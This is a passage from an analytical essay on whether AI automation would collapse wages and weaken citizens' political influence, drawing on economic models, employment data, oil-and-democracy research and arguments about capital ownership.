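The first row matches the earlier example, in which half of the weight was on human labor. Wages then rise to about 30, because people concentrate on the few tasks that hold back everything else. Wages lose nearly all of that gain as the share of tasks AI can do rises from 90% to 99%, so whether AI that can do "nearly all human work" makes workers rich depends on which of those figures "nearly all" means.

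Korinek and Suh show that labor stops being scarce once the share of tasks machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital (here, AI labor) and L is the amount of human labor. In the example, that threshold is 100/101, or about 99%, whatever the elasticity. At that point, the tasks only people can do no longer employ everyone, so some workers have to take jobs that machines can also do, where they earn only what it would cost to use a machine. Competition between workers then pulls everyone's wage down to that level, however essential the remaining human tasks are.

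An economy can postpone this point by building more machines. With 1,000 units of AI labor, people would stay scarce until machines could do 99.9% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment, which gives workers more machines to complement, keeps pace with automation, which gives machines more tasks. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the model, wages may fall if automation moves too fast, even if some tasks are never automated.

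The model's four main scenarios differ mostly in how the hardest tasks are distributed:

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They rise as output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
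| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The periods of 5 and 20 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the model can't be evidence of when wages might collapse. With the model's starting values, a collapse takes wages to about 36% of their initial level, not to zero, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. Wages do worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as certain minerals. If 10% of income goes to the owners of such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages do better if AI also automates research, because workers then benefit from faster technological progress.

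In all four scenarios, employers automate a task as soon as doing so is feasible and profitable. The simulations therefore explore the effects of displacement, but they assume that society does not decide to restrain it.

### Essential work and everything else

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) separates the ability to replace workers from their actual replacement more sharply. He assumes that AGI makes it feasible for computers to do every kind of work and that computing power grows without limit. But work that takes a lot of computing power may still be cheaper for people to do, so some of it may never be worth automating.

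He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay constant while everything else grows. Producing energy and moving goods are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and judicial work may be supplementary, and he suspects that academic economics is too.

Restrepo proves that AI eventually does bottleneck work of every kind, though people may work alongside it. Suppose only people maintained the power grid. As computing power grew, the rest of the economy could expand but the grid could not, and the electricity shortage would become more and more expensive. Eventually it would be worthwhile to use AI on the grid, even if people had a comparative advantage there. Ricardo's reasoning allows this because it doesn't require both trading partners to specialize. A partner much larger than the other can produce both goods, and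 its costs then set their relative price.

People can keep doing supplementary work, but the cost of the computing power that could replace them limits their wages. If replacing a hotel receptionist takes $8 of computing power an hour, the hotel won't pay the receptionist more than that. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argued most human work won't be automated, but in his paper he raises only the possibility that much of today's work "may never be automated".

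Restrepo's most reassuring result is that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. In his proof, some workers set up a zone without AGI and go on working as they used to. An efficient economy could gain nothing from this move, so their work must be worth at least as much outside the zone as inside it. He admits that the proof fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for resources such as land, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of many of them.

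The result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two papers measure change from different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy where computers do no work, while Korinek and Suh start from one where machines already do about 61% of tasks and have raised wages well above what people would earn without them. Workers today are more like those in Korinek and Suh's model.

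In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows, but this could take a long time. He puts the capacity of all today's computers at about 10^21 operations per second, and that of a single brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, the world's eight billion people would have between about eight thousand and eight million times the capacity of its computers. Total computing capacity has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2007. At that rate, computers would match people's capacity in roughly 20 to 40 years, and labor would still receive about half of all income at that point. More efficient AI would shorten that time.

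The consequence named in his title matters more for structural AI risk arguments than the level of wages. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes "we would not be missed". Everyone could have a job and decent pay while the economy no longer depended on them, so keeping people employed is not enough to preserve implicit alignment.

### Work that people reserve for people

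Some customers might insist on a human being. Restrepo doubts that this would protect many jobs, because AI could make up for lacking a human touch by being much better in other ways. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Few patients might then insist on a human therapist, or at least few would pay much more for one. His argument is weaker where customers value a service because a human performs it. People still watch human chess players, for example, though computers have beaten the best of them for decades.

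Demand of this kind could support high wages even if it made up a small part of the economy. Suppose people came to spend 10% of all income on human services, the rest went to the owners of machines, and the economy grew tenfold. The labor share would fall from 60% to 10%, but total wages would rise by two thirds. But this demand depends on who has the money. People who own AI companies might go to concerts and hire tutors, while AI systems that controlled their own capital, as Kulveit imagines, would probably have little use for either.

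A society can also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that people keep doing after machines could do them, such as those of judges, lawmakers and priests. One extension of their model uses separate curves for the tasks that machines can do and the tasks that society lets them do. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages can keep growing instead of collapsing if the government starts slowing automation in year 14.

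In Korinek and Suh's model, a policy can keep AI from replacing workers even when it is able to. The policy costs little at first, but the lost output grows until the economy is giving up almost everything it could have produced. Public support for the policy might also weaken as AI improved. Korinek and Suh note that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, people might find it hard to justify leaving cases to human error.

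### When competition overrides choice

This growing cost is why structural AI risk arguments rely heavily on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep human staff to fall behind. They also point out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.

Another advantage they mention is legal. Employers pay payroll taxes on workers and have to follow rules on wages and safety, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour, of which $8 is tax, and an untaxed AI system costs $25. A profit-seeking employer will choose the AI system, but would choose the worker if the government taxed neither, because the worker would then cost $22. So although competition makes employers respond to costs, those costs depend partly on legislation.

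A national law can stop companies from undercutting one another at home, but it doesn't bind companies or armies abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that competition might ensure that automation happens whether or not it makes people better off in the long run. Dafoe described the general mechanism in 2015 and named it military-economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organizing themselves, and those that become richer or stronger as a result conquer the others, outgrow them or inspire imitation. Societies that resist these changes eventually adapt or disappear, even if nobody wanted the result.

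Dafoe thinks competitive pressure to adopt a technology shows up mainly in comparisons of whole societies over centuries, so it is compatible with the open choices that historians find in the details of one invention. His theory gives determinism a cause but also makes it conditional, because the pressure disappears if the competition does.

MacInnes and colleagues (2024) extended this reasoning to the internal structure of states. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), their "Anarchy as Architect" framework treats international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them from one another, as a competitive filter. The filter limits which institutions can survive and steers technology toward whatever makes states more competitive. A state that protected human jobs at great cost might not survive. But the filter only removes states that fail to compete, so several quite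 different kinds of state could remain.

Historical data support the mechanism but show that its strength varies. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that states adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, and that changes in the concentration of power later affect adoption. Leaders promote technology partly because they fear attack or coercion. If the pressure to adopt depends on how power is distributed, alliances and treaties might reduce it, though an agreement on AI would need a way to catch cheating.

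The pressure to adopt new technology can change quickly, as it did in Japan. For more than two centuries, Japan's rulers restricted contact with Europeans and could safely fall behind them in military technology, because no foreign fleet forced them to catch up. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy.

How much a holdout would lose depends on how much AI would have raised its growth. If AI raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, then after 20 years a country that refused it would have an economy about 18% smaller than an otherwise identical rival's. Many countries would accept that loss for something they valued. If the rival instead grew 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios after full automation, its economy would be about 18 times as large as the holdout's. The holdout might still survive, since many small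 countries live next to much larger ones, but it would depend on its neighbors' restraint.

A country facing competition could also choose to automate only some jobs. It could automate its factories and weapons but keep human teachers and judges, and it would lose little security if those jobs made up a small part of its economy. AI might itself make agreements between rivals easier to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI negotiators could share secrets with one another, settle on a deal and then forget everything else, so that rivals could bargain without revealing their plans.

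Competition is most likely to override a choice not to adopt a technology when the advantage is large and comes quickly, rivals can use it to do harm, and nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back. Full automation could meet all of these conditions, but mentioning "competitive pressure" isn't enough to show that it will.

### What employers have done so far

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share reporting recent AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by about 2031, though the spread of a technology often speeds up before it slows down. The increase is weak evidence of replacement, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or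 AI runs a whole department. The pace fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organizations adopt AI slowly.

Payroll records offer more direct evidence. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, even after controlling for changes affecting whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs had no similar decline. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the economists put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

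Remote work is another possible explanation for the gap. Many of the exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and employers may have become reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't easily train in person. The 2025 paper found a similar pattern in jobs that people can't do remotely, which suggests that remote work explains at most part of the gap. Even if AI caused all of it, a gap among people in their early twenties is far from the replacement of nearly all labor. Employers may be using AI only for the routine work they used to give beginners.

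Software is the field where AI can do the most, so it should show the clearest effects. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, each release involved more than twice as much of it as before.

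One explanation is that the main bottlenecks were always deciding what to build, checking that it works and finding people who want it, rather than writing code. AI that speeds up only the coding would then make the people who do these other tasks more valuable. Developers might also be using AI to produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

### Why partial substitutes cannot settle the matter

All this evidence concerns AI that can do some of the tasks in a job, whereas the capability premise is about AI that can do nearly all of them. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's formula, wages rise almost fivefold as the share of tasks AI can do goes from 50% to 80%. An economist living through that period could measure the effect perfectly, conclude that AI benefits workers, and be wrong about what happens between 90% and 99%. The economist might also estimate a low elasticity of substitution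 from data on an economy in which people still had to do important tasks, and that elasticity could change once they no longer had to.

Job losses are just as hard to extrapolate. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages collapse and later recover, so a few years of payroll data aren't enough to tell whether a fall in young people's employment is an early sign of permanent displacement or a temporary result of AI arriving faster than the investment that complements it.

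Cases in which a machine replaced a whole occupation are more informative. In 1891, Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone exchange that could connect calls, the switchboard operator's central task. But the Bell System, which ran most American telephone service, didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978. This history supports the view that machines that can replace workers eventually will, but also the view that adoption is slow. However, former operators could look for work that machines couldn't do, whereas under the capability premise very little such work would remain.

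## Whether replacing workers costs people their influence over the state

According to the outcome thesis, once AI has replaced nearly all workers, people will lose their influence over the state whatever constitution they live under. No state has ever been able to do without its people, so the evidence has to come from partial cases, the closest being governments funded mainly by oil. Theories of why rulers once shared power also suggest what might lead them to take it back.

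### Work, taxes and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Winning people's cooperation usually takes fewer resources than forcing it from everyone. A government that wants skilled workers also has to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in schools and the rule of law.

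Being needed is not enough by itself to give people influence. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no say in government. In Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work but cannot vote. Workers gain power over a state when they can safely withhold their work, which migrants who risk deportation for striking can hardly do.

People can also have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments are very wary of cutting their pensions. Pensioners have votes and allies among workers who expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, people would still have their votes, but they would have no indispensable workers as allies.

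The comparison with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil, depends on how few workers are needed to produce it. An oil field can pay for a government while employing a few thousand people. A large data center might do the same, and under full automation it would need almost no workers.

### Oil wealth and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such governments are less democratic. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, rated each state's democracy from 0 to 10, and examined whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted the rating five years later. He controlled for the state's earlier rating, income, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that reliance on oil lowered the rating by about 1.5 points in a state as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or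 Kuwait.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. If its income were $800 a person, it would lose 0.93 points within five years, but if its income were $8,000, it would lose only 0.16.

Exports of other minerals were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and its revenue mostly goes to private owners. The difference could arise because governments listen to people whose work they need, or equally because the government doesn't receive most of the money from farming.

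One possible mechanism Ross examined is that people who pay no taxes make fewer demands on the government. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the influence of taxes disappeared within two or three years. Ross also cites the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

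Governments can also use oil money to buy support or suppress opposition. Ross found some evidence for both. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but he found no evidence that they employed more soldiers.

The main weakness of Ross's study is that countries with and without oil may differ in ways he did not measure. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. Ross reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that removes permanent differences between countries and so relies on changes within each one.

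Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this problem central to their criticism of earlier work. They assembled much longer historical records to track each country before and after it became rich in resources. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight showed the expected pattern. Democracy rose along with resource wealth in 19, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern.

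Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that this comparison has no control group. Without one, we can't tell whether oil helped or slowed democratization. Oil countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil did so much faster.

Andersen and Ross also think the effect of oil changed. Haber and Menaldo's records begin in 1800, but no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. In the 1970s, governments across the developing world seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One study Andersen and Ross cite estimates that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

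The rate at which countries became democracies fits this account:

| Period | Chance of becoming a democracy each year, without much oil | Same chance, with at least $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Over 22 years, the later rates compound to a chance of about 56% for countries without much oil and 29% for countries with it. The yearly rate after 1980 was only 0.74% for countries producing at least $500 of oil per person.

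The result holds with fixed effects, which answers the main criticism of Ross's original study. But Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove nationalization caused the change, because they lack reliable data on when each government took control. They also estimate that oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states after 1984. Oil seems to have made democracy less likely in these countries, but it was far from determining whether they became democratic.

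### Who receives the money, and when

Norway is the best-known exception. In 1995 its fuel exports were about 13% of GDP, close to Syria's 15%. Yet Ross saw no sign that large oil discoveries had harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and gave all men and women the vote by 1913, decades before its first big oil discovery in 1969. Its government also takes most of the oil profits, so public control of oil revenue doesn't always lead to autocracy.

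Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that the United States and Canada remained democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialize, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that resources may cause political harm only in certain periods or places. Andersen and Ross point to studies finding that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies.

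Most of the evidence from oil is about people who never gained political power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn that people in democracies could lose it. If AI followed the same pattern as oil, full automation would make it harder for people in autocracies to gain influence, but established democracies might be fairly safe. A strict outcome thesis is false for oil, because countries with similar amounts of it have had very different governments.

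Norway offers only limited reassurance. Its government still needs its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes. We therefore can't tell whether Norway stayed democratic because its institutions predated the oil industry or because oil never replaced its workers. Full automation would distinguish between these explanations, since a country could begin it with excellent institutions and soon need no one's labor.

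Even if oil does political harm only when governments capture the profits, private ownership of AI would not necessarily protect people's political influence either. When foreign companies kept most of the oil money, the people of oil countries still grew food, ran shops and paid some taxes. Under full automation, people would do none of this. Neither private nor government ownership would give a government a new reason to listen to voters. If it got most of its taxes from five AI companies, it would have good reason to please those companies, and if it owned the AI itself, it might not need to please anyone.

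### What oil states still need

A government funded by oil still needs people to work as soldiers and officials. Iran under the shah was a rentier state that spent much of its oil wealth on the military, but it depended on workers to pump the oil and soldiers to defend the government. In late 1978, striking oil workers brought exports almost to a halt, and the following February the army declared itself neutral and let the revolution succeed.

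Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need human agents in their security forces. These agents can refuse orders, and the government can't treat their families and neighborhoods too badly. If AI could run the oil fields, the police and the army, a ruler in the shah's position would face neither constraint. AI officials would also have no power bases from which to challenge him.

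The oil evidence may therefore understate both the danger and how badly such a government would treat its people. Rulers in the Persian Gulf spend heavily on their citizens partly to prevent demands for political change, and a ruler with nothing to fear from unrest would have less reason to do so.

Other differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. Ross found the largest effects in poor countries, while AI may first replace workers in rich democracies, where oil has done little visible damage. Citizens could also use AI, for example to check government accounts or organize a campaign. This would help only if the government allowed it and there were courts or elections in which their findings could make a difference.

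### Why rulers extended the vote

Tilly's account of bargaining over taxes and soldiers is one explanation of how ordinary people gained political power. Researchers have also proposed several reasons why people who already had the vote agreed to share it, and these lead to different predictions about a state that no longer needs workers.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasize the threat of revolution in explaining why elites extended the vote. They argue that the poor had no reason to trust an offer of money, because elites could withdraw it once the threat had passed. The vote was more credible because it gave people lasting power over taxes and spending. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for instance, followed serious riots, though it extended the vote mainly to the middle class.

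On this account, people who lost their jobs would be weaker but not powerless, because they could no longer strike but could still revolt. Automating the police and army would therefore threaten their influence more than automating office work. A government that no longer feared its people could stop paying them a basic income. Even the right to vote is secure only while abolishing it would hurt the powerful.

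Other researchers emphasize mass warfare. States that needed millions of soldiers had reason to offer them something in return. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. War can't be the whole explanation, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

If states gave people the vote mainly because they needed soldiers, autonomous weapons matter more to people's political influence than AI that replaces office workers. The end of conscription is a partial test. Britain stopped calling up young men in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from people it no longer planned to conscript. Political rights can therefore outlast the need that produced them, but both countries still recruited volunteers and taxed workers, so this is weak evidence about a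 state that needs neither volunteers nor workers' taxes.

Competition between elites is a third explanation. In 1867 a Conservative government in Britain roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmaneuver its Liberal rivals, though the Liberals won the next election. Historians can also read the reform as a response to unrest, because reformers had held huge demonstrations in London's Hyde Park. When one event fits more than one explanation, it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

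Of the explanations for why people have influence over the state, elite competition is the most hopeful for people without jobs. Politicians trying to defeat their rivals need votes whether or not the voters work. This source of influence could survive full automation as long as several groups competed for power and elections decided who won. It would disappear if one party or company controlled the most capable AI and could ignore election results. If this explanation is right, the concentration of AI is a greater concern than the number of jobs it replaces.

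None of these theories treats employment itself as the source of political power, so the effect of AI on citizens' influence depends on which roles it replaces and in what order. If AI took over offices and factories but people still served in the army and police, citizens would lose the power to strike but might still be able to resist the state.

### Owning the machines instead

People whose work is no longer valuable might still own valuable property. Shareholders don't need to work for a company to receive its profits, and humanity as a whole now owns all capital. On this view, people could live on the output of machines and use their wealth to keep the state responsive to them.

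Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies that landed aristocrats were once such a class. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics. Industrialization needed enormous investments, so they seemed perfectly placed to profit from it. Within 100 to 200 years they had become marginal or irrelevant, even in many countries where nobody overthrew them by force.

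Beren thinks this happened partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways. Aristocrats could sell their estates and invest in industry, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily identify or buy into. Landlords also knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. They could not estimate this for factories, so industrialists kept more of what they earned.

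AI agents that could own property might build up wealth in the same way. Suppose people owned everything at first but let 1% of each round of new wealth go to AI agents. In Beren's simple model, people's share would shrink by 1% each round, falling to half after 69 rounds. If people captured only half of the new wealth each round, their share would fall to about 0.1% after ten rounds. Fast growth would make the rounds shorter, but people might still become much richer than they are now.

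The analogy overlooks an important difference, which is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were human, so humans still owned the property. AI systems reduce humanity's share only if they can own property or control it for their own ends. Beren proposes preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build them. His argument is therefore quite sensitive to policy, because a law against AI ownership would prevent much of the transfer of property from humans to AI systems.

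Such a law would not solve another problem he raises, that owners have little control over the companies they invest in. Managers know far more than shareholders, especially shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of firms. If AI systems ran the companies and made decisions that no investor could follow, people might still receive dividends but have little influence over how the economy developed.

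Trammell raises a different objection in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Even if humans own all the machines and humanity keeps all of its economic power, most people could lose theirs because they own very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no stocks. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half owns, and a modest house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centers.

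Trammell describes the effect with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If full automation sent all income to the owners of capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. He thinks the coefficient could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

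In practice, he expects the rich to save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would keep growing. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a version of the argument in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers. Everyone's wealth would then grow at the same rate, so the distribution would stay roughly as it was when AI took over all labor. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that this could leave society with a permanent ruling caste.

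Beren expects old fortunes to lose ground and Trammell expects them to dominate, largely because they make different assumptions about who owns the AI entrepreneurs. In Beren's scenario, independent AI agents start companies and keep some of the profits. In Trammell's, the entrepreneurs are property, so their profits go to their owners, and nobody can rise by founding a company. Most people would have little economic power in either scenario.

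Governments could respond by giving everyone a share. Trammell argues that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on income from it, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous. The tax would have to be global partly because owners could otherwise move their capital to countries without it. National schemes would also leave poor countries behind. Today these countries can grow quickly by combining imported machines with underused workers, but that advantage would disappear once machines could run without workers.

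Alaska already has a small scheme of this kind. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because the state was short of money. The fund survived, but residents received only what their government chose to pay, despite their legal share of the wealth.

Beren is more optimistic about politics than about property. He expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks that growing welfare states will probably distribute a large surplus to people who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that redistribution merely shifts the burden onto the state. If Beren is right, voters would have time to secure a share of AI's profits after losing their jobs. But they would have to use that time to make the share hard to take away, for example by protecting it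 in the constitution and keeping the police and army dependent on people who could refuse an order.
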